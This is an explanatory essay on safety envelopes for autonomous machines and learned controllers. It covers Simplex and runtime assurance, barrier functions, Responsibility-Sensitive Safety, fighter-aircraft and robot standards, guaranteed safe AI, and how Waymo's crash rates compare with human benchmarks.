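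Much of the argument assumes that the safety layer always works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the layer fails on 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when the machine needs it. If the learned controller heads out of the envelope once every 100 hours, the machine leaves it once every million hours. If the controller does so every hour, the machine leaves it once every 10,000 hours. The layer makes these failures 10,000 times rarer, but their rate still depends on how often the controller errs. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that the layer should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and can't replace that confidence.

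### From Simplex to runtime assurance

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, partly so that operators could try new control software on a running plant without endangering it. Sha's article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) illustrates the principle with the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

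A Simplex system combines an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, with a monitor, a switch and a simpler backup controller. In each control cycle it goes through four steps:

1. The untrusted controller outputs a command.
2. The monitor calculates which state the machine would reach by carrying out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
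4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise the switch sends the backup controller's command to the motors or brakes.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers have to certify only the backup controller and the decision module (the monitor and switch). Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the learned controller. The switch can do this as soon as the danger has passed, which may make it alternate repeatedly between the two controllers, or it can keep the backup in control until the machine meets a further condition.

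Runtime assurance is the broader term for any architecture in which a monitor overrides an untrusted controller before the machine leaves its envelope. ASTM International published the first standard for it, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The standard allows several backup controllers, for example one each for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Two of them can be needed at once, so the switch that selects a controller needs an order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft then crosses into forbidden airspace. A second edition of the standard allowed for filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

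*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the untrusted controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the backup, the guarantee no longer holds, which is a reason to run them on separate hardware.

Engineers can check the backup controller's plans during operation instead of certifying the controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine that always stores a plan that has passed the check and ends in a safe state. If the backup controller produces a plan that fails, the machine follows the stored one. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally output unsafe commands.

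### Why the switch has to come early

An invariant set is a set of states that the machine, under a given controller, never leaves once it is inside. Hobbs and colleagues explain why engineers need one with the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that checked only for contact with the wall would detect no problem, even though no controller could prevent the crash. The envelope must therefore exclude every state from which a collision is inevitable. Simplex designers shrink it further, to the states from which their particular backup controller can recover, which *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region.

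For a car whose backup controller simply brakes, the recovery region follows from the stopping distance. If the car travels at speed *v*, needs a time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *b*, it can stop within a distance *d* as long as

*v·t + v² / (2b) ≤ d*

Suppose an obstacle stands 20 m ahead, the reaction time is 0.5 s and the brakes slow the car by 4 m/s². The inequality limits the car to about 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h. At that speed the car covers 5.4 m before the brakes act and another 14.6 m before it stops. If the monitor lets the car reach 12 m/s, the car hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s even under full braking. The monitor must also predict whether the car will still satisfy the inequality at the next check, because a car at 10.8 m/s travels more than a metre between checks if the monitor runs ten times a second. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², the limit drops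 to 8 m/s, so the guarantee depends on a correct value for *b*.

For machines that cannot brake to a standstill, Hobbs and colleagues mention other backups, such as circling at a safe altitude for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. Every backup has to end in a state, or a repeating pattern of states, where the machine can safely remain.

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) write the requirement for an emergency-braking system as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that emergency braking from any state in the envelope S must lead to a state that is also in S. They add that the envelope itself is uncertain in an open environment.

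### Reachability analysis

In reachability analysis, engineers start from the collision and work backwards. They calculate every state from which even the best possible control could not prevent a collision, and the envelope is every state outside that set. If gusts or other drivers can disturb the machine, the engineers assume the worst disturbance within a stated limit. This gives the largest possible envelope for the model, so the monitor intervenes only when necessary.

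For a car approaching a wall, a simple formula gives the highest safe speed. Ignoring reaction time, it is √(2bd), or 12.6 m/s in the example above. For most machines nobody can find a formula, so a computer has to solve the problem on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, a model with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and would need 10²⁸ points.

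Engineers can avoid the grid by having the machine simulate its backup manoeuvre from its current state in every cycle. The machine then checks only one trajectory, but it may intervene earlier than necessary, and the prediction gets less accurate the further ahead it goes. Christian Pek and colleagues used a related method for cars in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020). Their software calculates every place that other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds, and lets the car carry out a planned manoeuvre only if it also has an escape path that avoids all those places.

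### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each state *x* a number *h(x)*, which is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. The command *u* must satisfy

*dh/dt ≥ −α·h*

where α is a positive constant (the general version allows other increasing functions of *h*). Far inside the envelope, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine can't cross.

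A filter based on this inequality changes the command as little as possible. In every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

*minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h*

For the car, *h* can be the spare stopping distance, *d − v·t − v²/(2b)*. With the figures above and α = 1 per second, the filter lets a car 20 m from the obstacle accelerate at up to 3.25 m/s² if it is travelling at 6 m/s. At 8 m/s, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, and at 10 m/s it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the learned controller's command meets the requirement, the filter passes it on unchanged. The passenger feels a gradual correction instead of the sudden full braking that a simple switch would cause.

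The difficulty is finding *h*. A barrier function is valid only if, at every point of the envelope, the motors and brakes can carry out at least one permitted command. The spare stopping distance meets this requirement because the inequality never requires the car to brake harder than *b*. For a walking robot or an aircraft, finding such a function can take a specialist months.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

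Traffic adds a problem that a wall doesn't pose, since other drivers also make choices. If a car had to stay safe whatever they did, it could never leave the garage. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye responded in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns common-sense rules, such as keeping a safe distance and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. A car following another in the same lane must keep at least

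*d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)*

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at *v_r* and may still accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*, after which it brakes at *b_min* or harder. The front car travels at *v_f* and brakes no harder than *b_max*. With a stationary obstacle in front and no acceleration during the response time, this is the stopping-distance formula again.

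Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b_min* = 4 m/s² and *b_max* = 8 m/s². The rear car must stay 40 m behind the front car. If engineers assume the front car never brakes harder than 4 m/s², 15 m is enough. The choice of *b_max* is a decision about acceptable risk, because a higher value protects against harder braking but leaves a longer gap, which other drivers will fill. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that such models must include but does not set their values.

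A car that follows the RSS rules should never cause a crash, and if everyone followed them there would be no crashes. But RSS doesn't prevent other people from driving into the car.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | No disturbance within the stated limits can force the machine into a collision | Correct equations of motion, correct limits on disturbances and enough computing power |
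| Control barrier function | The machine stays inside a chosen set, with the smallest possible change to each command | Correct equations of motion and a valid barrier function |
| RSS | The car does not cause a crash under the rules | Other road users accelerate and brake within the stated limits |

All of them also assume that the machine has accurate obstacle positions. A learned detector often supplies those positions, and a later section discusses what happens to the guarantee when the detector is wrong.

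### An envelope for fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and saved him less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

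The system fits the Simplex pattern, with a human as the untrusted controller. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it builds a profile of the highest points ahead and constantly recalculates the path a recovery would take. If that path would intersect the profile, the system takes over.

Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can override it or switch it off. The ranking helps keep the system in use, since one pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off and lose its protection. To find out how late the system could act, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers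 concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). *Auto GCAS*, a page from around 2019 by co-developer Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, and claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Neither tally includes flight hours, missed collisions or false pull-ups, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The saves are still strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive.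 The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

The record is stronger evidence for the architecture than for its use in cars, because mountains don't move and the system can locate them from a map without a learned component.

### Envelopes for industrial robots

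Factories long kept robots behind fences, which also serve as safety envelopes. To let people work next to a robot, engineers can use speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to slow down or stop before a person can reach it. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, includes this method. The minimum distance between person and robot is the sum of how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves in that time, and an allowance for measurement errors. Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s.

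Suppose a robot arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 s to react and then stops in 0.3 s over 15 cm. In those 0.4 s a person can walk 64 cm, and the arm moves 10 cm before it starts to brake. With the 15 cm braking distance and an allowance of 20 cm, the robot has to begin stopping when the person is 1.09 m away. A laser scanner can measure that distance without any learned component, because it only has to detect that something is there.

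Another method permits contact but limits how much it can hurt. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, whose contents went into the 2025 edition, lists force and pressure limits for different parts of the body. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned intelligence, also describes these limits. The pressure limits come from experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure became painful. The robot may press on the chest with up to 140 newtons, or twice that in a brief impact. Given the specification's figures for the mass and stiffness of a chest, this means that a robot with a moving mass of 10 kg may hit it at no more than about 0.6 m/s. If the robot holds a sharp tool, the pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit.

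Contact limits protect people even if every sensor misses them, because the robot can enforce the limits by controlling its own speed and force. However, the robot has to be slow and light to meet these limits.

There is no count of accidents prevented by safety envelopes on robots in use, as there is for the aircraft system. Larry Layne (2023) found 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a stationary robot struck a worker, often during maintenance, when people have to go inside the fence. These figures mostly cover older robots, so they provide little evidence of how well the newer methods work.

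### Filters around learned robot policies

Since 2025, researchers have put barrier-function filters around vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results. Its filter builds a map of occupied space from depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation from physics, to get *h*, a smooth function that is zero at every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space between obstacles. The filter applies the inequality at points spread over the whole arm and any object in the gripper, and the learned model needs no retraining.

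They tested it in simulation on 1,600 episodes in which obstacles stood near the target or along the route. For comparison, they also ran VLSA, an earlier filter by Hu and colleagues (2025), which surrounds the most threatening obstacle with an ellipsoid and keeps only the gripper away from it.

| | No filter | VLSA | VLPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 23.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% |
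| Task completed | 49.1% | 68.1% | 55.5% |
| Task completed without a collision | 18.3% | 54.4% | 52.1% |

Both filters raised the overall success rate, because collisions had been ruining many attempts. But in tasks that varied the target object, VLPSA lowered the success rate from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent, partly because the model kept reaching for objects that the filter prevented it from touching.

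A collision still occurred in 8.8 per cent of episodes, although a filter over the whole arm should in principle allow none. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator. The filter cut collisions by a factor of almost nine, far less than the factor of 10,000 in the invented example above. The scenes were deliberately difficult, so the figure can't be used to estimate a rate per hour in ordinary use. The team also ran the filter on a real robot arm, which picked up a banana among obstacles and twice completed the task while a person and a ball kept getting in its way. These demonstrations were too few to yield a failure rate.

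A filter can also push the learned model into situations it never encountered in training. Römer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by allowing the filter only to slow the robot along the path the model chose. They report task success up to 68 per cent higher than with filters that steer the robot off that path, including barrier functions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) argues that braking can't help when something blocks the path permanently, and instead trains the model on demonstrations that complete each task by different routes.

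Some researchers want filters to cover more than collisions. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues, who use barrier functions to enforce common-sense rules, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The proof covers the robot's movement, but another learned model selects which rules apply, and no proof covers that selection.

### Keeping learned components out of safety functions

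The strict form of the second view forbids learned components in the safety layer. In functional safety, a safety function is one that the machine needs to reach or keep a safe state, such as using a laser scanner to stop a robot. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any but the lowest of its four integrity levels.

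ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, offers a finer scheme. It sorts uses of AI by how closely they touch a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI component |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside it but cannot make such decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system, with the same distinction |
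| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside it, with enough separation that it cannot affect it |

The report also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards, but they need additional, identifiable methods for Class II. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III.

A neural network inside a Simplex system typically falls under level C. The network can't disable the backup controller, but it can cause the backup to be needed more often, as in the example of the layer that fails once in 10,000 demands. The same network at level A1 would need far more evidence. Designers can therefore reduce the evidence required by moving the network from A1 to C, even if the network itself is no better.

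A certified safety envelope works well for a robot arm with a laser scanner beside it. It is harder to build for a car, because a scanner can detect an object on the road but can't distinguish a child from a plastic bag. A car that stopped for both would avoid hitting the child, but it would endanger the traffic behind it when it braked for a bag.

TR 5469 describes options and imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. EU law doesn't adopt the strict form either. Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, manufacturers may use self-evolving machine-learning components for safety functions if an independent body assesses them.

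### Guaranteed safe AI

The ambitious form of this view would extend the safety envelope from one machine's movements to almost anything an AI system does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. If the guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of harm, someone still has to choose that limit, as in the first view.

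The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to test this in areas such as electricity grids. In the original plan, experts would write the world model and the specification with help from AI. A powerful AI system would then design a controller and supply a proof, and a much simpler program would check the proof. The AI would not have to be trustworthy, since a wrong proof would fail the check. During operation, a monitor would compare the world model's predictions with what happened and switch to a backup controller if they diverged, as in Simplex.

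Late in 2025 ARIA dropped a planned second phase that would have funded a dedicated organisation for the machine-learning work, because general-purpose models from the leading companies were improving so quickly. The programme now puts more weight on the mathematical tools that people and AI systems use to write models and specifications and to check proofs.

Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only through a model. The model can be good enough for a bridge or a braking car, but nobody has a model of human biology good enough to prove a new molecule harmless. Even a perfect model would need more detailed measurements of the current state of the world than anyone can collect. It is also hard to specify what to prove, because "harm" has no agreed mathematical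 definition and nobody could write down a complete definition of a pedestrian.

Nora Ammann, who has worked on the ARIA programme, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that engineers never have perfect models, so they use conservative ones that cover a range of possible behaviour. In her view, the guarantee was always relative to the model, and people can inspect and dispute a written model far more easily than the inside of a neural network. The approach also does not need a model of everything if each application is narrow.

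The reply is convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers know the equations and can measure the voltages. It doesn't answer Dickson's molecule example, where a model conservative enough to be trustworthy would probably reject every drug. A self-driving car falls between the two, because engineers understand its brakes much better than they understand how pedestrians behave.

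## Third view: accept a system that does better than what it replaces

In the third view, a machine is acceptable if it causes less harm than the people or equipment it replaces. This criterion is called positive risk balance. Society already lets people drive, even though nobody can prove how a human driver will treat the next pedestrian. Applying the criterion doesn't require a theory of how the machine works. For driving, it means comparing the machine's injuries per mile with those of human drivers.

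The case for this view begins with the risk that people on the road already bear. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and their death rate has stayed at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, that is nearly 43,000 deaths a year. Cars that were only 10 per cent safer would prevent about 4,300 of them if they drove all those miles. A regulator who keeps such cars off the road leaves people to make the same journeys with a more dangerous driver.

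Refusing a safer system is easier because nobody can name the people it would have saved, while anyone can watch a video of a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept what human drivers do.

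A fixed limit can also be too loose or too strict. It may allow a car that is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces, as the EU's indicative figure may, or ban a car that would halve the number of deaths. Positive risk balance avoids both mistakes, provided the comparison is right.

### RAND's case against waiting

In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, tried to calculate how many lives might be lost by waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. Their model has eight variables, including how safe the cars are at launch, how fast they improve and how fast people buy them. They ran it for 500 possible futures.

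In one future, cars 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve until they are about 90 per cent safer in 2035, and after 40 years they drive 80 per cent of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In another future, regulators insist that the cars be nearly perfect, and sales begin only in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more, so the cars take just 30 years to reach 80 per cent of miles, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 futures, although in some the totals were about equal.

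Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that allowing autonomous cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Most of the benefit would come from getting much safer cars sooner, because cars that are 10 per cent safer save few lives by themselves. This assumes that cars improve by driving many miles on public roads and that small test fleets with safety drivers can't drive enough of them.

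For at least one company, that premise now looks wrong. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had an injury-crash rate about 80 per cent below the human benchmark after only 7.1 million driverless miles, according to a study by its own researchers. Americans drive about that far every minute. Large safety gains evidently didn't require widespread use, so regulators didn't have to choose between a slightly safer car now and a much safer one decades later. This weakens RAND's argument for accepting a car that is 10 per cent safer, but strengthens the argument against delaying one that is already 80 per cent safer.

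RAND also noted that human error causes more than 90 per cent of crashes, but self-driving cars would not automatically prevent them all. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimates in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* that cars would prevent only about a third of crashes by perceiving more than people do and never being drunk or asleep. To prevent the rest, developers would have to program the cars to put safety ahead of speed and convenience, and competing developers may choose differently.

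Kalra thought the right time to launch probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She didn't recommend launching as soon as the cars showed an advantage, because a single crash by a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband had worked on Google's driverless car and co-founded the robotics company Nuro, and said that this did not influence the report.

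### Better than which driver?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes the crashes of people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose, with invented figures, that these people drive a tenth of all miles and cause eight injury crashes per million miles, while careful drivers cause one. The average is then 1.7. A self-driving car with a rate of 1.2 would be 29 per cent safer than the average driver but 20 per cent more dangerous than a careful one, so a careful driver would take on extra risk by switching to it.

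Injury rates depend on the car as well as the driver. An insurance study of Waymo's vehicles, discussed below, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars, but 90 per cent fewer than for recent models. Both figures describe the same Waymo fleet, so people driving recent models must have had about 20 per cent fewer injury claims than average. A machine 10 per cent better than the average human-driven car would therefore be worse than a person driving a recent model. The choice of baseline hardly matters for a company like Waymo, whose lead is large, but it would determine whether a system with a small advantage is acceptable.

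Waymo uses a stricter comparator for its software in simulated conflicts, a modeled driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. This driver is never drunk and is always looking the right way when something goes wrong, which even careful people can't manage. The model works for individual conflicts but is hard to convert into a crash rate, because no one records how many miles people drive in that state. A comparison that starts once the conflict is under way also leaves out a driver's ability to avoid it by slowing down earlier.

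Britain has had to choose among these comparators. Besides the "careful and competent" standard, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also aims for roads to be safer with automated vehicles than without them, which is positive risk balance for the country as a whole. The Act leaves the details to a Statement of Safety Principles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) is a consultation on a draft of that statement, and it ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026.

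It recalls three standards that the Law Commissions, which advise on reforming the law, put forward before the Act:

1. a machine should match a competent and careful driver;
2. it should match someone who never causes an accident through their own fault;
3. it should do better overall than the average driver.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions wanted machines to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. Taken literally, the second standard would allow no crashes that are the machine's fault, while the third would let drunk drivers lower the required level of safety. The government proposes the first, which UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving also uses.

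Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the first standard too low for machines that never get tired. The government mainly answers that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. The behaviours people listed for a better-than-careful driver were largely the same ones they had listed for a careful driver. A higher bar might also add British requirements to the international ones and delay the vehicles, along with any safety benefit they bring. This last point is also RAND's argument, and it holds only if the vehicles that pass are safer than the drivers they replace.

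"Careful and competent" isn't well defined either. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, which is working out how to assess automated lane-keeping systems, takes it to mean a driver good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. That is a much higher standard than an ordinary licence holder meets on a good day.

The government also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some time, British trials will be too small to show whether vehicles meet one. Police data are also unreliable in some areas, and collision counts come too late to help at authorisation. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as responding to hazards proactively and adapting to the weather. The government expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers.

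Inferring how a driver will perform elsewhere from a short test is safer for people than for machines. An examiner who watches someone drive well for 40 minutes can assume a good deal about how they would drive on the next street, because people see the world in much the same way. A neural network can drive just as well for 40 minutes and then fail on a slightly altered image that no human would find difficult. Yearly monitoring under the draft statement partly covers this risk by comparing the fleet's results with the Act's two aims, but it happens only after the vehicles are on the road.

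### How to build a human benchmark

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so comparing an automated system with human drivers requires both counts for each. Most of the difficulty is in the counts for human drivers.

Comparing raw crash reports would make automated vehicles look much worse than they are, because human drivers report a far smaller share of their crashes. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, under its Standing General Order. For years this included trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. By contrast, NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, and the share is higher for crashes that only damage property.

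One remedy is to correct the human figure. In the running comparison on its safety website, Waymo applies the 32 per cent estimate to injury crashes. Dividing the reported number by 0.68 to account for the missing crashes raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's 82 per cent advantage in injury crashes would shrink to about 74 per cent. The 32 per cent estimate is a national average, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the figures for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which people are more likely to report.

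The opposite remedy is to remove minor crashes from the machine's crash count. IIHS did this by reading each report and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

The human crash figures also have to come from roads like those the fleet uses. Waymo takes its human figures from the counties where it operates and counts only passenger vehicles on roads other than motorways. It then weights the figures by where its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that drives 70 per cent of its miles in the centre should be compared with 4.8. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, it looks slightly worse than human drivers before the weighting and almost 40 per cent better after it.

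The benchmark must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers collide after 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash figure as the benchmark makes an operator look about 70 per cent worse than it is.

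Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data include only vehicles that struck something or were struck. If a robotaxi brakes oddly and two cars behind it collide with each other, neither side of the comparison includes the robotaxi.

### What the mileage shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's website compares their crash record with that of human drivers on several outcomes, regardless of who was at fault. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own staff. The most recent of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. It sorted crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly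 worse than human drivers.

The most useful outside check is the IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off. That left 736 crashes across all companies, of which they judged 22 per cent serious enough for a person to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles. The first row below shows the resulting rates, as given by Smart Cities Dive.

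| Outcome | Period | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash a person would report to the police (IIHS) | 2021 to 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Crash with any injury (Waymo) | to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo) | to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

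The evidence is weakest for the least and most severe crashes. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers report few of their collisions this minor, so no one knows whether Waymo has more or fewer. For crashes worth reporting, Waymo's advantage is clear overall but varies by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

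The two analyses agree closely on injuries. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, and Waymo found 82 per cent fewer. A difference this large would be hard to explain away, because Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold to have the same injury rate as human drivers.

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Average drivers would have had 58 such crashes over the same distance, and Waymo reports 55 fewer, which leaves three. A fleet that averaged 8.8 over that distance would still have three or fewer about one time in forty, so the true reduction could be as low as 85 per cent. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and sets a case aside as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time. Each such case that turned out to be serious would lower the reduction by nearly two percentage points.

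It is not yet clear whether the same is true of deaths. At the US national rate, which is only a rough guide to city streets, 271 million miles would bring three or four deaths. At half that rate there would be about two, and a count of two would be unsurprising at either rate, so Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths. It cites a simulation in which its software replaced drivers in real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation included only crashes that human drivers had, and the software may have fatal crashes that no human would.

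Werling and colleagues set three inequalities for positive risk balance. Waymo's record on city streets satisfies the one for injuries of any kind, with a safety factor of about 5, and the one for severe or fatal injuries, with a safety factor of at least 6. It is not yet known whether the record satisfies the third, which covers deaths alone.

The types of crash also help explain the advantage. Over Waymo's mileage, average drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Average drivers would have injured pedestrians in 93 crashes, and Waymo did so in 7. The gap is smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes. Average drivers would have had 169, and Waymo had 88, which is nearly half of its injury crashes. The Waymo car is usually the one in front in these crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per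 cent less often than people do.

Other drivers hit robotaxis from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit cars driven by people. If cautious robotaxis often caused such crashes by braking unexpectedly, they should be hit from behind more often than other cars. Their caution therefore doesn't seem to do more harm than it prevents, at least in collisions that involve the robotaxis themselves.

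Insurance claims are a different kind of count because they come from the people who say they were harmed. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Compared with recent human-driven models, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. These are liability claims, which mostly leave out crashes that were plainly someone else's fault, so Waymo's low crash rate isn't just due to luck with other drivers.

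### Whose data, and whose roads

Critics object that the operator supplies the data. Waymo writes the crash reports, counts the miles and helped with the insurance study, and even IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. Waymo can reply that federal law requires the crash reports and that anyone can download the data behind its comparison. The insurance claims come from people with a strong incentive to file them.

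The wording of the reports is a subtler problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a language model to read crash descriptions from all US operators and compared its answers with the tick-box fields on the same forms. In 20 of the 112 crashes where an airbag deployed, the description mentioned neither an airbag nor anything else that would make the crash reportable. The model also tended to adopt the operator's point of view. The fields showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Human readers may be less easily misled, but they read the same descriptions. Still, they would have had to miss two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for its rate to match the human rate in the IIHS study.

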